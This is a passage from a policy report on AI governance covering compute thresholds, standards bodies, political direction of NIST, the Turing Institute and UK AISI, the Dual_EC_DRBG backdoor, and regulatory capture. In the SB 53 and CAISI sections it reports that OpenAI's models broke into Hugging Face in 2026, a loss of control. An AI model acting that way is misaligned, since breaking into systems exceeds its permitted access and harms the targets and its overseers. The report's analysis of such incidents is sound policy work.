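| The reasons for the refusal | An individual explanation of the data and main risk factors | Probably not the full scorecard, which the lender may treat as a trade secret |
| A second opinion | A review by a human, who must consider her side | A different result |
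| A decision based on correct facts | Correction of wrong data about her | Removal of an accurate fact, such as her postcode, merely because it counted against her |
| To know how similar applicants fared | Disclosure of relevant documents, if she sues for discrimination | A copy of the lender's fairness tests on request |
| A ruling on whether the refusal was fair | A court's ruling on unlawful discrimination | A ruling by the regulator, which decides how far to investigate her complaint |

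A discrimination claim would suit her question best, because equality law concerns how the lender treated people, not how it documented its system. She would first have to show facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and the lender would then have to disprove it. But a letter about card balances gives her hardly any such facts. The Information Commission can demand the lender's test results, which she needs but cannot ask for, though it may have no reason to look.

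### Where the computing thresholds came from

Laws on the most advanced AI models are motivated by concern about what the models can do, but many of these laws measure the amount of arithmetic used to train them, counted in individual operations such as a single multiplication.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not explain the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. Hardly any model had used that much computing, so the requirement would apply to the next generation of models rather than existing products. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how state bills continued to use the figure. California's SB 53 adopted it. Supporters of that bill argued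 that it would apply only to companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

The Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in closed negotiations in December 2023. The Commission reasoned that models trained with more computing tend to be more powerful, and that the threshold would cover the then leading models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The AI Act treats computing as an approximation of a model's abilities, and the Commission can adjust the threshold without a new Act.

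One advantage of computing as a measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using computing only as a first filter to identify models for notification and closer evaluation. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Forecasters expected compute thresholds to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. American regulators now have to worry that the 10²⁶ threshold covers too few.

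### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on outside estimates might have wrongly placed some of these models above a 10²⁶ threshold.

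Counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would not bring the models back over the threshold, because SB 53 and Anthropic's figure already include both. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms this for the law, and backslashN (2026) noted it for Anthropic's figure in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be over the threshold.

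SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. The Act does not require its developer to publish a transparency report when releasing the model, cover the model in its published safety framework, or report a critical safety incident involving it. Anthropic could keep doing all this voluntarily, but the attorney general could not fine it for stopping.

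Some of the Act's duties apply to the company rather than to a model. A developer that has trained even one model above the line remains a "frontier developer", so its employees keep their whistleblower protections. A company that never crosses the line has no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the Act's other test, annual revenue above $500 million, only separates large developers from small ones among those that have already crossed the line.

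The legislators expected the definition to become outdated. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The finding does not address frontier models that fall below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but legislators would have to change the law to adopt them.

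The EU's Act is better placed. Its threshold is ten times lower, so a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be well above it. The EU also counts computing used to generate artificial training data. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, its size and how many businesses use it, and the scientific panel can prompt it to do so. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties unless it can show why it should not. Below the threshold, the AI Office has to notice the model and make the case itself, and it has little staff time to do so.

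Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law used the EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵, according to Quartz (2026). A lower number would help for a while, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing. A second test based on what a model can do would last longer, though someone has to write it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI proposal for specifying its override of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods and thresholds on which its duties depended.

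Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two models could therefore have the same loss but very different hacking abilities, and a law that limited only loss would treat them alike.

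### Who answers the value questions

Choosing between equal approval rates and equal treatment of creditworthy applicants is a moral decision, and so is choosing how much risk to tolerate before a law applies. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that "the real rule-making" would arguably occur in standardisation.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that words such as "fairness" raise hard moral questions, and that European standards bodies can respond in three ways. They can answer the questions themselves, although they are private bodies whose technical debates tend to exclude the public. They can write down whatever consensus already exists, which the three scholars found one major standards body usually does, but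 this leaves the hardest questions to companies while the standard gives a false sense of safety. The scholars prefer the third way, which is to require testing, documentation and public reporting so that people closer to each use can make the moral choice with good information.

In the loan case, a standard of the first kind would specify one of the two measures. The second kind would require the lender to consider bias and keep a record. The third would require the lender to publish both comparisons, so the applicant could see how other people had fared. That is the best of the three for her. But it would not oblige the lender to act on the results, so a lender with an unflattering result might publish it and change nothing.

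Concern about legitimacy has grown since 2024 because the European standards bodies have handed their most delayed AI drafts to small groups to finish. The Commission's review is only a partial safeguard, because it comes after a committee has made the moral choices.

In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman uses examples from the EU, China and the United States to argue that people who draft standards make moral choices under political and economic pressure. Standards appeal to governments because they seem to offer a neutral way through a moral dispute. She argues that admitting these choices may make standards less useful, because other countries and companies have less reason to accept a standard as the single best method if they can see that it reflects somebody's values.

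The choices in a standard are political, as the headings of the Chinese standard show. Whether admitting this weakens a standard depends on what gives the standard its force. China's is openly political but still works as a test, because a company cannot launch a public chatbot without filing. A voluntary American framework has no such backing, so it depends on people believing that its writers are impartial. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology that recent events have exposed the hidden politics of measuring AI risks. These events include the federal order against "woke AI" and an action plan that uses standards to promote "American values". Another example is the narrower list of risks at CAISSI, the NIST centre called CAISI until 2026. Companies outside the United States now have good reason to ask which parts of an American method are scientific.

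### What happens to the person harmed

Margot Kaminski (2023) asks in *Regulating the Risks of AI* what happens when legislators treat the harms of AI as risks. Risk regulation is usually based on the assumption that people will adopt a technology, so regulators try to fix its faults and give too little thought to not using it. Risk regulation works best on countable harms, and it can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. It is also seldom designed to compensate the people the technology injures.

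Kaminski distinguishes four kinds of risk regulation, which hold regulators and companies to account in different ways. The first is the heavily numerical risk assessment that American agencies have used since the 1960s. The second is the impact assessment, which environmental law uses as a form of democratic oversight. The third, a British version, directs regulators' attention to the largest risks. In the fourth, companies manage their own risks, as in NIST's framework. Most AI laws that refer to NIST borrow this fourth kind, which gives the public the smallest role. Under something closer to the environmental kind, people in the applicant's postcode might have been able to object before the lender started using the software.

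Her criticism about compensation fits the American state laws well. Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's 2024 Act, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. It fits British data protection law less well, because the loan applicant can sue for damage caused by a breach. Legislators also don't always assume that a technology should go ahead. The EU's Act, for example, bans some uses of AI.

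Kaminski also accepts, in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, that risk regulation seems a good fit for AI in many ways. Lawsuits are difficult because the harms often occur at scale, their causes are hard to prove, and some have not happened yet. These reasons apply much better to a model that might help someone build a weapon than to a refused loan. In the abstract of her article, she suggests that legislators also consider liability, design requirements and licences with conditions. Liability probably deserves the larger role for loans, where both the victim and the lender can be identified.

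### The case for testable rules and records

Defenders of technical rules argue that a requirement nobody can test is seldom enforced. Contractors that lacked some of NIST's security controls paid millions because assessors could count the missing ones, whereas prosecutors would struggle to prove that a chatbot was not "neutral". Mueller and Yoo (2025) call standards a vital opportunity if governments support them and design the institutions well, though not a cure-all.

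The reply is right that inspectors and auditors need something definite to compare with the facts, though it is less convincing about courts. Judges have enforced "reasonable care" for well over a century without a number, and in discrimination cases they decide whether a practice is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. But a regulator supervising hundreds of lenders cannot work like a court, because courts decide one case at a time, slowly, and only when somebody can afford to sue.

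The reply also holds that documentation duties create the records that later cases need. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on these grounds. Legislators risk fixing bad rules in place if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, so California makes companies disclose their practices and lets public bodies check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) agrees that regulation should start with compulsory transparency when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The loan case partly supports both reports, because the lender's file would be the applicant's best evidence if she sued, provided that it recorded the postcode deduction.

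Records help, then, when they cover the right facts and somebody outside the company can check them. SB 53 is weaker on both counts than its defenders suggest. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 in response to the bill's opponents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. The Act is designed to gather evidence, but it makes a loss of control reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury. This one injured nobody, so the Act did not require a report, even though the incident was highly informative.

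A new California law sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems. In November, a state review recommended compulsory standards for all AI companies, written by the state, with outside testing throughout training and release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes both. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January.

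The review also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If legislators copy that phrase into a statute, a laboratory that has one engineer approve each step could argue that the cap does not apply to it.

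## Funding, appointments and political direction

A few words in an institute's text can decide whether a lender, a contractor or an AI developer has broken a rule, so it matters who influences the people who write them. Since the start of 2025, the British and American governments have told their institutes what to study and what to drop, and the White House has also told its institutes what to call the subject.

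### Four questions about independence

Ministers and scientists often call an institute independent without saying from whom or in what respect. Readers can check the claim more easily by asking who pays for the work and how soon they could stop; who appoints the head and on what grounds they can dismiss her; who chooses the subjects; and who can change, delay or block a publication.

Neither a secure post nor a long grant gives a director much freedom on its own, because she could still lose her job or a minister could cancel next year's budget. The table gives the formal position of the three main institutes.

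| | Alan Turing Institute | NIST and CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the government, through a core grant and contracts | Congress, through the Commerce Department's budget | The government |
| Who appoints the head | The charity's trustees | The president picks NIST's director and the Senate confirms; the department picks CAISSI's | The government |
| Who sets the agenda | The trustees, within funders' conditions | Congress by statute; the White House and the commerce secretary in between | Ministers |
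| Who approves publication | The institute | NIST, under the department's rules | The institute, as part of the government |

The Turing is formally the most independent of the three, because it is a charity whose trustees choose its chief executive. But its leaders agreed to change direction about six weeks after a minister with no formal power over them wrote a letter.

### The technology secretary's letter to the Turing

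The Alan Turing Institute had an income of £45 million in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, then awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years. That is about £20 million a year, less than half of its income in 2023–24. The institute had to win the rest from customers and funders with their own views on what it should study.

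In a five-year review of the Alan Turing Institute published by EPSRC (2024), an independent panel praised the research but wanted the institute to change how it was run. More than a dozen universities backed the institute, and the panel called its governance structure a "hindrance", as Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). At the end of that year, 93 staff said in a signed letter that they lacked confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects.

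In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but said its "current reliance on public funding" meant it had to deliver value for money (Villegas, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, 2025).

Kyle said the Alan Turing Institute should get the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year. Further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He wanted the institute to put defence and national security first, redirect its other work to support them, and have executives with a background suited to the new focus. He also offered more embedded defence staff and a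 new supply of "high-quality research problems".

He also wanted the reforms to make the Turing less dependent on government money from 2026–27. The two demands are hard to reconcile, because an institute that specialises in national defence has few possible customers other than the government.

Kyle doesn't seem to have mentioned publication, but the shift to defence affects that too, because defence customers often keep results secret. *Explaining decisions made with AI* was useful to firms, and to the Greek regulator that copied it, because anyone could read it.

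The Turing's leaders published their reply on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the defence work and promised to continue work on health and the environment where this served the government's missions and the interests of private funders, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation on 4 September. The new direction continued after Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month.

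Peter Kyle's letter probably had more influence on the Alan Turing Institute's new programme, and on who would lead it, than on its project cuts. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* overstates the letter's effect in crediting it with the removal of 78 projects. Girolami had announced the cut to 22 projects three months before Kyle wrote, which already left 82 without a future at the institute, and some of the 78 had finished or moved elsewhere.

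Staff meanwhile took their complaints outside the institute, accusing its leadership of misusing public funds and failing to deliver the institute's mission, and the Charity Commission opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that includes EPSRC, did not investigate the complaint but passed it to the institute, the organisation that the staff were complaining about. As a funder, UKRI may have had no power to investigate a charity's internal affairs.

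For regulation, the most important loss may be the Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme, which worked with the ICO on explaining AI decisions. Both of its co-directors had left by September 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view on the programme's possible closure (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Staff alleged that managers had told them ministers were not interested in digital society and policy (Times Higher Education, *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

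If the allegation is true, no minister had to forbid the work. Managers can drop a subject because they guess the funder wants that, which leaves no instruction to publish or challenge. The programme's troubles may also help explain why the Turing has no announced part in the ICO's new code on AI, though neither body has said so.

### What the reviewers decided in 2026

In April 2026 UKRI published a midterm review of the Turing, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It reported clear scientific excellence, but found the institute's value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". The review panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also asked for a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC, and for a plan by September that independent assessors would judge. Gurr resigned as the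 institute's chair the same week, having become permanent chair of the competition regulator.

UKRI answers to the department that Kyle had run, so its review was not a fully independent check on his letter. The review's main recommendation was close to his main demand, though the panel may have agreed with him on the merits. The panel also asked the Turing to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny, which suggests that the institute had let this lapse during the upheaval. This may be the most useful recommendation, because outside scientists are among the few people who can tell a chief executive that a politically convenient project is bad science.

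By 30 November a review had found "positive progress" on value for money at the Alan Turing Institute, Times Higher Education reported. The institute has therefore satisfied its funder for now, on the funder's own terms. No review seems to have assessed whether it could still write a regulator's guidance.

### Staff cuts and new names at NIST

The American changes began with staff. In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025). The plan targeted employees on probation, who are typically in their first year. They are a small minority at an ordinary laboratory, but they made up most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff because the institute was so new. The institute had also just lost its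 director, and NIST had no permanent head.

The institute survived, and its successor was evaluating Chinese models in 2026. But the episode showed that a government can empty a new institute of staff in a few weeks without changing a law or giving a reason related to the institute's work. The founding documents of new institutes don't reveal this weakness.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that national security had been used as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute, however, had no power to limit anyone.

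The new mandate directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Demonstrability cannot explain this list. It omits discrimination by hiring software, which is easier to demonstrate than an AI-assisted chemical attack. It also omits loss of control over a model, which became demonstrable in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though the words "such as" leave room to add it. The list makes more sense as a statement of what the government counts as national security. On that reading it is a legitimate policy choice, but the word "demonstrable" presents it as a scientific one.

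According to NIST, the centre must also represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That doesn't make the statistics in its uplift draft wrong, but a European official who adopted the draft would be taking a method from a body whose mandate includes resisting some European rules.

In May 2026 the AI Safety Consortium, through which outside organisations work with NIST, also dropped "safety" from its name. According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the consortium would continue some of its earlier work. This left unclear how much safety work would continue for the members who had joined to do it. NIST invited new organisations to apply.

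### The instruction to edit the AI Risk Management Framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The instruction would affect some of NIST's texts much more than others. In the main framework, one category under "govern" gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and one item under "measure" concerns the environmental impact of training models. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, which lists "information integrity" and "environmental impacts" among its 12 risks. If NIST deleted both, the profile would no longer prompt a company to check whether its chatbot spreads falsehoods about an election. Several state laws cite the latest version, so the deletion could affect them too.

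The 2020 Act gives material on bias some protection that material on misinformation lacks. In it, Congress told NIST to define qualities that include fairness, and a White House plan cannot repeal an Act. NIST could shorten or move the passages on bias, but dropping the subject altogether would be hard to reconcile with the statute.

NIST does not appear to have carried out the instruction. Its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework by its old name after an update on 30 September 2026, along with a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. The delay of more than a year may mean that NIST is reluctant, busy or following its usual slow procedure of drafts and comments. During that time, anyone relying on the framework has known that an edit is due but not what it will change.

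### Super Intelligence

President Trump complained about the word "artificial" at the launch of the same Action Plan (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). Fourteen months later he told the United Nations that the United States would replace the word. On 29 September 2026 he signed the executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and must not acknowledge the old terms in any applicable setting.

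Trump's order that US agencies call AI "super intelligence" covers letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other "non-statutory documents" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It does not change Acts of Congress, and it uses the existing statutory definition of AI to define Super Intelligence. Stanciuc reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). That period ended on 28 November.

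NIST changed the title of its main page within a day, and CAISI became CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence". CAISSI's page still links to a post on "AI agent evaluations" and to a "CAISI assessment" of a Chinese model. Read strictly, the order would stop NIST from mentioning the title of its best-known AI publication.

Renaming causes more problems for a technical body than for a press office. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, and most people would say no such system exists yet. Under the order, the word also covers a bank's credit-scoring software. A reader who opens NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" could reasonably expect a study of hypothetical superhuman systems but will find advice on testing ordinary chatbots. International standards bodies and the EU still write "artificial intelligence",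 so someone will have to translate the terminology in any text NIST gives them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep the old term "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". He signed the order alongside new laws on AI at work, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term either, except for models near or past the threshold of real superintelligence. A company in San Francisco may therefore find the same chatbot described by different terms in state and federal documents.

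The order has not changed any measurement or test, so it has probably affected the substance of NIST's work less than any of the other interventions. It still shows most clearly who approves publication, because the White House has now chosen the central word in every NIST report on the subject.

### "Safety" becomes "security" in Britain

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris. The government said the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, as Meyer noted. The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities and has since received more money.

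Kyle announced the change himself. The institute is part of the government and no Act sets out its tasks, so he did not have to persuade trustees, whereas he later had to at the Turing. Ministers could restore the work on bias or close the institute at any time without a vote in Parliament.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower remit. Few other public bodies can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, whereas Britain already has a data protection regulator and an equality regulator to deal with bias. But the equality regulator's budget had been shrinking in real terms for years, and the Turing's policy programme was losing its leaders in the same year. Each decision looks defensible alone, but together they left the two regulators with fewer public researchers to ask about unfair algorithms.

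### Dual_EC_DRBG

All these interventions were more or less public. The most damaging known case of outside influence on a NIST standard was secret and concerned cryptography.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA).

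The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points mathematicians can add together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number, s, and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates s × P and takes the first coordinate of the result as the new s.
2. It calculates s × Q with the new s, and outputs the first coordinate with 16 bits removed.

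Suppose an eavesdropper knows the number d for which P = d × Q. She takes one output and tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, checking her guesses against the next output, until she has the full point s × Q. She then multiplies it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The first coordinate of s × P is the generator's next secret number. From then on she can predict everything it produces.

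Whoever chose the points could have picked d first and calculated P from it. Nobody else could find d, so no outsider can prove that the NSA kept such a number, and the back door remains a suspicion. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the problem at a conference in 2007 without accusing anyone. The standard explained how users could make their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to pass federal validation.

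NIST kept the method for six more years. In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the method, and in 2015 it published the standard without it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method a default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In late 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had swapped in a different Q, apparently to exploit the same weakness.

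A committee of outside experts reviewed NIST's procedures in 2014. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST then adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including transparency and openness, and promised to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

Asking the four questions would not have revealed this, because the NSA didn't pay NIST, appoint its director, set its agenda or formally approve its publications. The NSA supplied expertise that NIST was short of, and NIST trusted it. Institutes that test AI models depend in a somewhat similar way on the companies that develop them. Public comment didn't reveal it either. Before NIST published the standard, cryptographers pointed out a separate flaw, a slight bias in the output, but NIST was free to go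 ahead anyway.

### When political direction is legitimate

Elected governments are entitled to direct the bodies they fund, and an institute that answered to nobody would be worse than one that answers to a minister. At the Alan Turing Institute, unelected managers chose the 104 projects. UnHerd (2025) argued that Kyle's letter followed widespread criticism of the institute for having little effect on British AI and failing to prepare the government for major advances. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted it "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). Many of the institute's staff had also lost confidence in its leaders, though for different reasons.

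This is a strong argument for letting ministers choose subjects, but a much weaker one for letting them choose findings. British research policy has long drawn a similar line under the Haldane principle, with ministers setting broad priorities and researchers judging individual proposals. Kyle's call for more defence work is mostly a choice of subject. The instruction to edit the AI RMF is harder to classify. The White House may stop paying NIST to study misinformation, but readers take the Generative AI Profile as a list of the risks that experts found. If a risk is removed on political orders, readers will wrongly assume that the experts changed their minds.

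*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies three conditions for accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, to those who govern AI, including UK AISI. Outsiders must be able to see what a body does, a competent forum must be able to make it justify itself, and that forum must be able to impose consequences. These conditions can also be applied to ministers. Kyle could impose consequences on the Turing, yet the public first learned of his letter from Politico. Anyone who defends political direction on the ground that ministers are accountable should want it published.

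Fixed terms protect an institute's head from dismissal over an unwelcome result, but the government still chooses who gets the job. Britain's Information Commissioner had a single term of up to seven years under the Data Protection Act 2018 and could be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. None of the heads of the three institutes has comparable protection. Such a rule might not survive in the United States, because presidents have argued with growing success in the Supreme Court that they must be able to dismiss the heads of executive bodies.

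Long grants give an institute limited protection from political direction. The Turing was about a year into a five-year award when Kyle wrote, and the prospect of a review was enough to put pressure on it. A remit written into statute protects better, as the position of fairness in the AI RMF suggests, and elected politicians still control it because they wrote it.

Published comments work only if the institute has to answer them. The ICO must explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation from the panel that will advise on its AI code. If NIST had been under the same duty in 2006, it would have had to defend Dual_EC_DRBG in writing to people who understood it.

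The easiest safeguard is to publish the reason for each change. If NIST does delete references to misinformation from its framework, it could mark the passages that the White House ordered it to remove and keep the 2023 text online beside the new one. The administration would still get its edit, but a state attorney general or a company's lawyer would know that the deletion came from the White House and that NIST's scientists had not stopped considering misinformation a risk.

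## Dependence on industry and loss of expertise in regulators

Institutes depend on the companies they study as well as on ministers. UK AISI and its American counterpart can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and they recruit from the same small group of researchers as the developers. This dependence creates a risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of those it depends on.

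Regulators, in turn, rely on institutes. A regulator that can always ask an institute how a filter works has less reason to employ someone who knows, and may end up unable to tell good advice from bad. That could happen even if the institute is honest.

### Three theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. A company with a lot at stake will organise and pay for a favourable rule, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Officials cooperate because they gain something, such as a future job or political support. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses Stigler's conclusion to argue against writing new laws for each new technology.

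Evidence of this kind of capture would show both that a rule favours the companies behind it and that the officials who wrote it benefited. An institute cannot grant licences, but it could, for example, design a test that only smaller developers fail, and its staff could then take jobs at the larger ones.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described "information capture", which requires neither payment nor bad intent. American agencies must consider everything people send them about a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how much people send. Companies can afford to keep sending data, memos and objections. Public interest groups run out of time and money to read it all and drop out, leaving overstretched officials to hear mainly from one side. Wagner thinks this can defeat even officials determined to resist it. Evidence for it would be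 groups dropping out partway through a rulemaking and the text then moving towards the positions of those who stayed.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 American requests and proposals about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

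That finding weakens only part of Wagner's argument. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments, which would contain much of the bulk. Wagner's account also includes meetings and telephone calls, which a count of comments misses. A developer can also use its own unpublished test results to overwhelm an agency without citing anything. NIST has some protection because its texts are voluntary and no court will make it answer every comment. But it cannot check a developer's figures on a model that nobody else has.

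Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described three ways officials can sincerely come to see things as the industry does: they regard people in the industry as their own kind, look up to them, or know them socially. In one of his stories, a bank executive in 2010 introduced himself to a man who worked for the bank's regulator, mistaking him for a member of the new consumer protection team. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

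Staff at AI safety institutes often studied with the people whose models they test, and they go to the same conferences. Kwak admitted that cultural capture can't be proved in most cases, because a person's beliefs always have several possible explanations. He repeated this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). An institute could at least look for it by giving the same anonymous test results to staff who have worked for developers and staff who have not, and comparing how worried they are, but none seems to have tried this.

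### What 17 interviews can show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes failed lobbying and bad policies that companies had no part in. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts in American government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and with a few in Europe.

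| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies affect which problems policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby and take part directly in making policy |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what policymakers find out |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers defer to prestigious people in the industry |
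| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

Interviews suit this subject because much influence is private, and a congressional staffer can describe a meeting that left no record. But interviews cannot show how often something happens or whether it changed a policy. The table therefore shows which channels experts notice, and agenda-setting may rank first only because it is easy to see. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' side is missing.

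Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Most worried about weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory is best known for predicting strict rules that keep out competitors. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which suggests that they would struggle to agree on whether a given policy harms the public interest, a problem for any study of capture. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, considers the Deepwater Horizon oil spill a fairly clear case because the public was so obviously unprotected, but few AI policies have failed so visibly.

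Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 examples of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their categories include companies breaking or evading the law, which is misconduct that doesn't require a captured official. They state that they did not measure the extent of capture.

### Access, test results and jobs

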